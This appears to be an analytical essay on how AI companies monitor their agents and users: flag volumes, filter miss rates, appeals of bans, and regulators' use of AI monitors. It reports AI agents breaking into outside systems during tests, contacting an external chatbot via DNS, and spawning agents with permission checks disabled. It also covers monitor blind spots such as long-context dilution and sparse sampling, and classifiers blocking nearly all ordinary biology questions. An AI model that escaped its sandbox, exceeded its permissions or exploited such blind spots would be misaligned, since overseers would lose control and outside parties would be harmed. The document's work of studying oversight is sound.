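In April, Anthropic explained how it narrows many flags to a few using two monitors. The output monitor reads only what an agent writes, including its reasoning, and covers all such output from the most common agent setups for most employees. The context monitor also reads the prompts, but only for a sample of traffic. It covers 25% of the exchanges in which a common type of agent takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It also rereads whatever the output monitor flags. Because most sessions contain many actions,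 the 25% sample still includes most of the prompts from common agents.

A second stage then removes common kinds of false alarm. In April, it removed 95% of the context monitor's flags. Another tool uses a model to summarise the remaining transcripts, then to summarise the summaries, until it has a short list of the most worrying actions. About 30 of these summaries a week reached a researcher. Anthropic developed this method for its wider safety monitoring, partly because a classifier that scores one exchange at a time cannot detect harm that only appears across many exchanges.

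Anthropic says its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts.

| Anthropic's main internal platform, per week | Transcripts | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|
| All transcripts | 50–100 million | 100% |
| Flagged | 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Left after filtering, at April's rate | 5,000 | 0.005–0.01% |
| Read by a person | 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

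People therefore read one in 2,000 flags and at most about one in a million transcripts. The 5,000 figure is a rough estimate, because the filters have probably changed since April and the 95% applied to only one of the monitors.

Any of these steps can discard a real violation. To test the second stage, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four passed. With only five cases, the true pass rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run this test on the output monitor's flags, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases the new version discards.

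Two accidents are more informative than the test. Claude Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs running on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on misbehaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic says it would have liked to see them. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because this one had already flagged both incidents.

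The context monitor, an earlier step in the process, catches fewer violations in long sessions. On one set of difficult cases, it caught 87% of the violations. That fell to 63% when Anthropic put a novel's length of harmless material before each violation, and to 32% when it also put the same amount after. The last test is less realistic than the others because in practice the monitor runs many times during a session. These results might not hold for an agent deliberately trying to evade the monitor.

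### What a low review rate can show

Reading only one flag in 2,000 is not necessarily negligent. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers investigated only about one income mismatch in fourteen. The mismatches they left alone may have cost the government some money, but they produced no false debts.

An unread flag at Anthropic likewise leads to no accusation. Its monitors flag five times as many transcripts a week as Robodebt sent letters at its launch, but nobody has to answer them. An AI company is therefore more likely to do harm by overlooking a true flag than by acting on a false one, as the welfare agencies did.

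Anthropic's search of its contractors' conversations also shows why the review rate is a poor measure. After Anthropic found that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic set aside deliberate testing and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62. Those 62 amount to about one transcript for every two million exchanges, roughly the same share that people read in an ordinary week. But this time Anthropic had accounted for every flag, and the main uncertainty was how much Sonnet 5 had missed.

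Anthropic could have people read a random sample of the discarded flags to find out whether its weekly filters discard serious cases. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, the true share of serious cases could still be as high as 1%, or about 1,000 a week. Lowering that upper limit to 50 a week would require reading about 6,000 flags without finding a serious case, which would take more than two years at the present pace. A random sample can reveal that a filter discards serious cases in bulk, but planting known violations takes far less reading when such cases are rare.

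*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to interpret the number of reviews. It defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much a company achieves. The 50 reviews are part of the oversight Anthropic achieves. That figure was about the same in April and August, although Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the need for review grew with that work, the gap widened. Chan and colleagues recommend re-examining past work to learn how well oversight performed, but they rank this as the most laborious of their measures of oversight.

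### Activity the monitors did not cover

OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic fell outside its monitoring. The figure covers only those agents, and some of the year's worst incidents happened elsewhere, during tests of what models could do.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while attempting cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, which quotes this admission, argues that OpenAI's routine monitoring of production traffic would have caught the problem. If that is right, OpenAI already had an adequate monitor but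 was not using it where it was most needed.

Anthropic had a similar gap. In its August account of the incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, it acknowledged that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It had watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident Anthropic had described to it, from April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

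The Next Web reports that the full search covered about 481 million transcripts and identified four such incidents, or one for every 120 million. At that rate, even a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a million would raise 120 false flags for each real incident. Perhaps no general monitor could have picked out these incidents. Checking whether a supposedly sealed test environment could reach the internet would have been much simpler and might have prevented them.

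In August Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be badly misaligned across the board, partly because its monitoring would have detected it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that Anthropic did not notice these break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted a search, and asks, "are you sure you would notice?" His objection is strong against any claim that monitoring will catch an incident in time to stop it, but weaker against the claim that Anthropic would find out eventually, because the company had kept the transcripts and found the incidents once it looked.

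Light sampling makes late discovery more likely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis of Anthropic's report, says that the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic that the monitor sampled at 0.2%. If each exchange had an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the monitor would read at least one exchange from a 100-exchange incident about 18% of the time, and from a 500-exchange incident about 63% of the time. It would also have to recognise the danger from the fragment it read.

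The same blog post describes an incident involving an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no transcript to confirm this. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, and says new controls would very likely have prevented agents from running with permission checks switched off.

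### When a person does look

Human reviewers can also discard a correct flag. Anthropic uses monitors to look for training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, that reward cheating. People decide what to do about each flag, and Anthropic found that they had wrongly dismissed some as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in training longer.

Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flags, whereas officials in the welfare programs usually erred by accepting what the machine produced. Wrongly dismissing a flag is easy when many flags are false, because a reviewer who has just dismissed thirty false alarms will probably give the next flag less attention. The number of flawed tasks had also begun to outpace Anthropic's ability to filter or fix them. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help more if reviewers were careless than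 if they lacked the time to investigate.

Reviewers can also reach the right decision slowly. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach a chatbot outside the company. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

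| Stage | Time |
|---|---:|
| From the agent's action to the flag | up to 15 minutes |
| From the flag to the start of human review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of review to the end of the run | 2.5 hours |

Almost 90% of the delay came after a person had started reviewing the run. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's documents that staff are expected either to dismiss a flag quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. This run lasted five times as long. The reviewer may have needed the time to understand what the agent was doing, in which case a clearer explanation from the monitor would have helped, but a faster monitor would not. Or the reviewer may have understood quickly and had to find somebody with the authority to stop the run, which a faster monitor would not have helped with either.

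OpenAI could have reduced the risk by pausing the agent as soon as the flag appeared, since a paused run can restart if the flag turns out to be false. But if Anthropic paused every flagged session until a person had read the transcript, nearly all of its 100,000 flagged sessions a week would wait indefinitely. Even the about 5,000 left after filtering would be a hundred times more than people now read. A company would have to limit automatic pauses to the most serious flags or have a second AI system release most of the paused agents.

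Anthropic's routine reviews almost always take place within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That is soon enough to find recurring bad behavior in a model and correct it in training, but too late to stop an agent that is deleting files.

### Testing monitors and reviewers together

Outsiders would learn much more from two measures that Pistillo and colleagues propose than from the number of reviews. One is the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the people backing them up miss. A company would plant known flaws, such as a code change containing a hidden way into a system, throughout its agents' activity, including the parts its monitors do not cover, and count how many nobody caught.

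In an invented example, a company plants 200 flaws.

| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---:|
| Planted | 200 |
| In sessions that the monitor covers | 160 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 140 |
| Still there after filtering | 100 |
| Recognised by a human reviewer | 60 |

The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 88% of the flaws that reach it, but the whole system misses 70% of all flaws. Even if the monitor flagged all 160 of the flaws that reach it and the later stages performed as before, reviewers would recognise only about 69 flaws instead of 60. The company would gain more by extending the monitor's coverage or loosening the filter.

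US regulators already require tests like this elsewhere. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, inserts images of fictitious weapons into the live X-ray images its officers are examining and records how often they notice. Medical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the regulator knows but they do not, alongside patient samples, or face sanctions. Both tests take place during normal work, so the results reflect the combined effect of staff, equipment and workload.

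Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors by planting failures in real transcripts. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were approving an agent's requests, not reviewing a monitor's flags. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI describes standards for its reviewers as future work. Apollo runs such tests for AI companies and would presumably benefit if they became standard, but airports and laboratories adopted them long before Apollo had anything to gain.

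These tests have practical limits. Anthropic's researchers read 50 transcripts a week, so if 100 planted flaws got through the filters in one week, they would crowd out the real cases. If only about five of the 50 transcripts contained planted flaws, it would take twenty weeks to reach 100. Somebody also has to remove each planted flaw before it reaches a working product. The results will probably be too favourable, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

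Their other measure is the time from an agent's action to an adequate remedy, divided into the same three stages as the OpenAI incident. They suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in this time as a warning, because it could mean that flags are arriving faster than people can process them. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can process 50 a week, so clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks.

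The arithmetic is right, but the example is too simple. Anthropic's monitors already produce 5,000 flags about every eight hours, and most never reach a person, so a surge of that size would overwhelm reviewers only if the flags passed the filters. Anthropic's researchers normally read fifty transcripts a week, but Pistillo and colleagues raise the possibility that they may be able to read far more in an emergency. If all 5,000 flags came from one incident, involving agents that a person could shut down together, they might need only one decision. The example is more worrying if the flags come from many unrelated agents, because somebody would have to decide each case separately.

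Time to remedy is also misleading if a company reports it without the miss rate, because it can include only the problems that somebody eventually noticed. A company could shorten its average by flagging only the most obvious cases, which people can settle quickly. The Anthropic incident that began in January and came to light in August would not have appeared in such a record until August, when it would have added about seven months to one entry.

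### Figures that companies choose to publish

All these records come from voluntary disclosures, and each company decides what to count. Anthropic's 100,000 flags come from its most-used internal platform, and in November OpenAI described monitoring its leading models in "most" settings. Neither company has published how many of the flags reviewed by its staff were correct, so outsiders can't calculate the precision of those flags, let alone of the much larger number that staff don't review.

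Outside assessors can fill some of these gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies did not have METR remove any information important to its conclusions. METR had less freedom in a later assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most of the decisive evidence in that assessment was redacted, and that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway.

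The companies deserve some credit for what they have released. Anthropic itself disclosed the unlogged agent, the lost deletion reports and the wrongly dismissed flags, and Mowshowitz, who criticises much of its reasoning, is grateful for information it did not have to disclose. But METR, unlike the Robodebt commission, can't demand internal emails. It sees only what the companies agree to show it, so a company that had measured a high miss rate could leave it out.

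## When AI providers' monitors act against users

Customers can lose a tool they work with every day when a monitor flags them, whereas nobody is accused when a flag on one of Anthropic's internal agents goes unread. AI providers act on such flags by refusing a request, moving the user to a weaker model, asking for identification or closing the account. This arrangement is the closest to the welfare programs, because the same organisation writes the rule, runs the detector, imposes the sanction and hears the appeal.

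### From a blocked answer to an identity check

Elena, a hypothetical developer, maintains the booking website of a small hotel chain. She suspects that its login page has a security flaw and asks an OpenAI model to write a working exploit to prove the flaw is real before the chain pays to fix it. A criminal could send the same request about someone else's website.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes how the company handles such requests. A fast classifier in the conversation monitor checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model assigns the answer to a threat category, which determines whether Elena sees it. If an account collects enough flags, OpenAI analyses it more deeply by machine and, in certain cases, has a person review it. The company can then warn the user, restrict access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, or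 suspend or ban the account. OpenAI also offers trust-based access, which gives more freedom to people who prove who they are and have legitimate security work to do.

OpenAI had expanded the system by September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some classifiers now read patterns inside the model as it writes, and pause the answer while a separate check assesses whether the answer is harmful. If OpenAI rates an account as higher risk, Astra also refuses most dual-use requests (those that could help a defender or an attacker), including many that it would fulfil for other users. A mistaken flag can therefore worsen the user's later answers too.

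In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits like Elena's under the standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the trusted-access tier for defenders. Until OpenAI approves her, Elena is unlikely to get the exploit, even though she has good reasons to ask for it.

OpenAI waits for several flags before it acts against an account, but this may do little to prevent mistakes, because the flags can all come from the same error. If the monitor wrongly flags one of Elena's requests, it will probably flag the next, because she is still testing the same login page. OpenAI explains on a help page that many apparently risky requests can lead to extra checks on everything the account sends, including requests unrelated to security. The checks are temporary, but new activity of the same kind extends them, so someone whose ordinary job looks suspicious could face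 them for as long as she keeps doing it.

If a company builds a product on OpenAI's models and one of its users looks suspicious, OpenAI may cut off the whole company. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* refers to a seven-day period and directs organisations to support if they want their access back sooner. A company can largely avoid this by attaching an identifier to each user's traffic. OpenAI can then cut off only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. This is an improvement on the Dutch tax agency, which knew every parent's name but still treated all the customers of a suspected childcare agency as suspects.

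### One model, two products

Anthropic gives some users different safeguards before anyone flags them. On 9 June 2026 it released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, went only to a small group of vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a newer version of the general product.

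At the launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions interrupted by mistake must be lower. But an average over all sessions doesn't show which users the mistakes affect. The blogger seconds0 put 120 ordinary exam questions to Fable 5, fifteen in each of eight subjects.

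| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions themselves were not the problem. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to estimate a precise rate, but all 15 in school biology triggered the safeguards, so the rate there is almost certainly high. A biology teacher would have triggered them with almost every question, though a philosopher might hardly have noticed them.

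Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests.

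That figure also gives a rough estimate of the old classifier's precision. If the requests that the new version lets through are harmless, as Anthropic believes, then at least 85% of the old classifier's biology flags were on harmless requests, and its precision was at most 15%. HMRC's child benefit suspensions were more precise, at about 39%. Even so, the classifier did far less damage, because the teacher still got an answer from a capable model and knew why the model had changed. Professional biologists lost more, because virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic concedes that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research. It has introduced a verification program to give life scientists access to less restricted models.

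### A downgrade without a notice

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was reserving the model's riskier cybersecurity uses for vetted professionals. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. If an account showed suspicious signals, the system sent that account's requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

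Some affected users had to discover this for themselves. On 12 February, a paying customer noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different, switched on its logs, and saw GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. The customer posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026). According to guidance posted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's forum, users could regain the better model by verifying their identity, and the company planned to add notifications but had not yet done so.

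OpenAI stopped downgrading users for cybersecurity reasons with GPT-5.4 in March and began blocking individual messages instead. In late April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still described the rerouting for GPT-5.3-Codex, by then with a visible notice, and counted dozens of false positives that developers had reported. Those reports give almost no indication of how many people OpenAI rerouted by mistake, because before the notice appeared, a user who never opened the logs would have thought the model was performing badly and would not have known to report the rerouting.

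### What reversed bans can measure

A banned user at least knows about the ban. The percentages in this table come from the three counts that Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives for each half-year.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
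| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 0.37% of its bans, but about 96 of every 100 bans stood because nobody appealed. Saying that more than 99.6% of bans stood would be true but misleading, because it would suggest an error rate below half a percent.

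To get from reversals to mistakes, one needs to know how many wrongly banned users appeal and how many of them win. If *R* is the number of reversals, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed, then

wrongful bans = *R* / (*a* × *s*)

assuming that Anthropic reverses only bans that were wrong. Nobody outside the company knows *a* or *s*, and the answer depends heavily on both.

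| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Success rate of their appeals | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 15% |

The first row is the most favourable case possible. The last two are plausible because someone with a free account can open another one faster than they can write an appeal.

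The total also combines different kinds of accounts. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, but also for breaches of its terms of service and for sign-ups from countries it does not serve. Suppose that 10.4 million of the 11.4 million bans were of accounts that fraudsters had opened in bulk and never contested. The 42,000 reversals would then all come from the other million bans, and at least 4.2% of those would have been wrong. Anthropic could publish the bans by reason and by method of detection. It already breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material by method, with 12,614 matches to known images and 2,018 detections by a machine-learning classifier.

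The rise in 2026 is hard to interpret. Between the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, and the first half of 2026, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, while the rate of appeals hardly changed. The monitors may have become less accurate as Anthropic used them more widely, the people who handle appeals may have become more lenient, or one large mistake may have produced thousands of easy reversals. The earlier figures don't help much, since most of the people banned didn't appeal then either, even in early 2025, when Anthropic banned the fewest accounts (690,000). Some appeals also concern bans from the previous period.

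Anthropic could estimate how often its bans are mistaken by having staff review 1,000 randomly chosen bans, including those that users never appealed. The estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points, though reviewers would be unsure about some cases.

### What the accused has to show

A developer who posts as sergeykomlev built a tool that let customers export their own account records. About a day after the developer finished it, OpenAI sent an automated warning for "Cyber Abuse". The developer's post, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, says that the developer explained the whole project in an appeal, but the response did not identify a prompt, a rule or anything to avoid in future. OpenAI upheld the warning and treated the decision as final. A later forum reply said the suggestion to give clearer reasons was useful and would be passed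 on, but gave no timeline.

Other users describe similar experiences. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a team says it lost its account in June 2026 for scanning its own app for weaknesses, and that OpenAI finally rejected its appeal. *False Positive Account Deactivation* reports a December 2025 notice with no link for appeals, and says the user sent in screen recordings to show that the deactivation had also blocked the help chat. These reports give only one side, and a real attacker would also claim to own the system being scanned. They are better evidence about the procedure than about anyone's innocence, because a guilty user would receive the same uninformative answer.

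Robodebt demanded old payslips, which people had at least once been given. A developer accused of cyber abuse has to prove that she owns a server or meant no harm, which may never have been documented, and has to guess which of several hundred requests the accusation concerns. OpenAI asks people who contest a repeated block to send the exact safety message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. This is manageable when a block has just appeared on the screen, but much harder when a warning arrives a day later.

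The user and the provider each hold part of the evidence. Users can usually reread their own conversations, and Anthropic lets people with banned accounts on most individual plans log in and export their data, which is more access than Seema Misra had. But the provider holds the flag, the score and the version of the monitor that produced them. Privacy rules can also remove evidence that would help the accused. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not store the requests of some business customers. OpenAI gives this as a reason it can't always explain why a different monitor, which watches for misbehaving agents, stopped a conversation. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, partly so that it can find and reduce false positives. Someone who expects to be wrongly accused may therefore be safer if the provider stores their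 requests.

It is hard to establish whether a person decides an appeal. Anthropic says that its Safeguards team can investigate a ban, which is not a promise that anyone will. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user complained of receiving a warning from OpenAI after ordinary work on web pages. The reply suggested that an editor the user had built might have triggered an automated detector, though according to the reply "only a manual review can confirm" the cause. OpenAI had apparently sent the warning before anyone did that review.

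Cost is not a good excuse for leaving people out of appeal reviews, because a large provider can afford the staff. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in half a year. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 full-time staff over those six months.

OpenAI admits in its system cards that account enforcement is a "coarse" tool that will catch some valuable defensive work. It offers trusted access as the remedy, so a wrongly flagged developer can escape enforcement by proving who she is, even if she can't prove that the flag was wrong. This is easier, but she still has to hand over identity documents because of somebody else's mistake. OpenAI also tells individual members to check their hardware security keys and the status of their identity verification.

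The identity check also makes errors. In August 2026, approved users reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they had lost access and that the verification page now listed them as ineligible. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* comes from a security researcher at a large company who had joined Anthropic's equivalent program without trouble. OpenAI's system accepted the researcher's identity documents but still denied access, and support staff said they could not escalate the case.

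### Reasons that help attackers

Providers have a serious argument for disclosing little. OpenAI leaves details out of its public safety reports because attackers could use them, and its own tests suggest this concern is justified. Before releasing Astra, it hired four private firms to attack the safeguards and told them at which stage each attempt had failed. According to OpenAI, this let them probe weak points far more systematically than an ordinary user could. A ban notice with the same detail would help a criminal who can keep opening new accounts. Even with this feedback, however, the four firms found no way past the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

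The content of the explanation also matters. The developer with the export tool asked which conversation had caused the warning, which policy it came under, and for a brief description of the behaviour at fault. OpenAI could provide all of this without revealing how its detector works. Providers already identify the offending request whenever they block one immediately, as Fable does each time it hands a question to another model. An attacker can collect such answers repeatedly, so telling a warned developer the same thing a day later seems unlikely to add much to what attackers can learn.

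OpenAI's best reply is that some attackers split a harmful project into innocent-looking steps across several sessions or accounts, and naming the messages behind a ban would show them which steps it had connected. This justifies withholding reasons in some cases, but hardly in a warning about exporting one's own records. A provider could also give fuller reasons to users who have verified their identity, since criminals can't get verified identities in bulk as easily as they can open accounts.

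The other defence is that a missed violation could be catastrophic. Anthropic used it to justify blocking nearly all biology. The defence is strong there because nobody can take back instructions for making a dangerous virus, while a wrongly blocked teacher gets a slightly worse answer. OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one of its biology safeguards, because it expects someone building a weapon to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to obstruct that person. The need for repeated help is a good reason to ban an account that is clearly being used to build a weapon, since the ban interrupts the whole series of requests. In doubtful cases, OpenAI can keep the account open and run extra checks or refuse more requests, which limits the danger without cutting off a user who may be innocent.

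Safeguards that stop more dangerous requests can also refuse more harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside group, tested OpenAI's safeguards on biology requests. GPT-6 Astra let through 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, about half the 33.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol let through. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Because very few people who ask about biology are trying to make weapons, nearly all the additional refusals will affect innocent users.

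Providers also lose much more from a miss than from a false alarm. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but the company still had to withdraw its best model from all users for almost three weeks. Anthropic restored it with a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but, as the company acknowledges, interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. When false alarms drive a programmer away, Anthropic usually loses one subscription, so it has far more reason to worry about another miss than about false alarms.

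## How regulators could use AI monitors, and what the law requires

A provider that bans a customer also hears the appeal, so a wrongly banned customer might want a regulator to check the provider. AI systems produce far more records than a regulator's staff could read, so the regulator would probably want its own AI monitors. If one of those monitors wrongly flagged a small company, the company could end up in Ana's position, facing an official accusation it lacked the evidence to disprove.

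### What regulators use now

The enforcement tools that US agencies already use mostly monitor industries other than AI. According to Karanicolas, the Securities and Exchange Commission's insider-trading tool compares the behavior of traders who profited with that of traders who lost money. The Environmental Protection Agency's software for choosing inspection sites improved the detection of hazardous-waste violations by 47%. If inspectors had been finding violations at 30 of every 100 sites, they would now find them at about 44.

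That result doesn't include a miss rate, which the agency could estimate by inspecting some sites at random.

Public examples of regulators using AI to supervise AI companies are scarce. When California acted against OpenAI in November 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and other alleged attacks, it filed an ordinary lawsuit. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Agencies may be using more tools than the public knows about. Karanicolas notes that surveys of government AI are probably incomplete, and that agencies may keep enforcement tools secret so that their targets can't game them.

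Existing tools for checking AI systems are mainly for companies to use on themselves. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns parts of the European Union's AI Act into automated tests. On one chatbot, the tests reproduced every finding of a 72-hour manual audit in 18 hours, but people spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures the tests flagged. A regulator with this tool would gather evidence much faster, but an official with 30 hours a week for reviews could handle only about two such systems a week.

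Some of the Securities and Exchange Commission's tools learn from past enforcement. A similar tool for overseeing AI companies would also have little to learn from, because regulators have brought few cases against them so far. Karanicolas warns that such tools may be badly prepared for new kinds of wrongdoing.

### What a regulator could delegate

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests applying ideas from administrative law, the body of rules for government agencies, to AI systems that do governance work. Congress has long given power to agencies that know more than it does about subjects such as air pollution, and that may drift from the purpose it gave them. Administrative law helps Congress and the courts control these agencies without matching their expertise.

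Under US law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. An AI system would likewise receive a limited task with a clear aim, and people would keep close control of matters such as the military use of autonomous AI. Courts that can't judge an agency's science can still check whether it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. Agencies must also let affected people comment, partly because those people often know things the agency doesn't. Caputo adds that an agency's freedom can be balanced with oversight, and that relying on someone more expert is not always a mistake.

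In one of Caputo's examples, an AI company lets an AI system decide where to focus red-teaming, which means attacking the company's own models to find their weaknesses. The system has to explain its choices, and a person approves any large shift. In another example, the system proposes a threshold for when a model needs a full risk evaluation, and an accountable person might still have to accept or reject that threshold. By the same reasoning, a regulator could let a monitor choose which companies to inspect but not let it rule that a company had broken the law.

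Administrative law did not stop Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal. Australia's tribunal corrected one debt at a time, and the Dutch courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Administrative law may still be the best model, but a regulator that copied it would need some way to stop a whole program when individual challenges keep succeeding.

Requiring reasons also works less well for an AI system than for a human official. Investigators can check an official's stated reasons against old emails, as the Robodebt commission did, but a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision. The analysts in the farming experiment repeated their agent's arguments as their own. Caputo hopes that studying models' internal workings and monitoring their reasoning could eventually give people more insight into AI systems than they have into human officials. Unless that happens,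 a regulator should treat a monitor's explanation as a lead to check.

Karanicolas also cites the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron, who object that if an agency hands enforcement to private contractors' tools, Congress might as well bypass the agency and hire the contractors itself. This is a good reason for agencies to keep their own experts, but the objection is weaker against a tool that only selects sites to inspect, because an inspector still has to recognise a violation.

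### Companies that automate their own compliance

AI could also help companies obey the rules. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to run safety tests, watch for incidents and write the reports that regulators require. This would make regulation cheaper, especially for small companies, which struggle more with compliance costs. O'Keefe and Frazier generally place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how strictly to regulate AI.

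One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the compliance work. The proposal includes a sample law restricting the export of certain models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify the models it covers, with illustrative limits of 1% each for the system's false positive and miss rates and $10,000 per evaluation.

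Even a system that met both limits would get many of its flags wrong if few models were covered. If it checked 1,000 models, of which 10 were covered, it would flag about 10 correctly and another 10 by mistake, so half its flags would be wrong. That is acceptable for a first check, and the sample law also requires a readable summary for human review.

The limit on misses would be much harder to verify. To be 95% confident that the miss rate was below 1%, the Secretary would have to test the system on about 300 covered models, and it would have to catch every one. There may not be 300 independently built models that can help a novice engineer a pathogen, and they shouldn't be built just for a test. The law might therefore never take effect, even with dangerous models already in use. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that with a trigger, regulation may come too late if the risks arrive before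 the tools.

They also suggest that a company that properly uses an approved tool could face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied unless the regulator shows otherwise. This is riskier than the trigger because it legally protects violations the tool misses. It resembles the English presumption that a computer was working correctly, except that here errors would harm the public. If the regulator's monitor used a model similar to the company's, it might miss the same violations.

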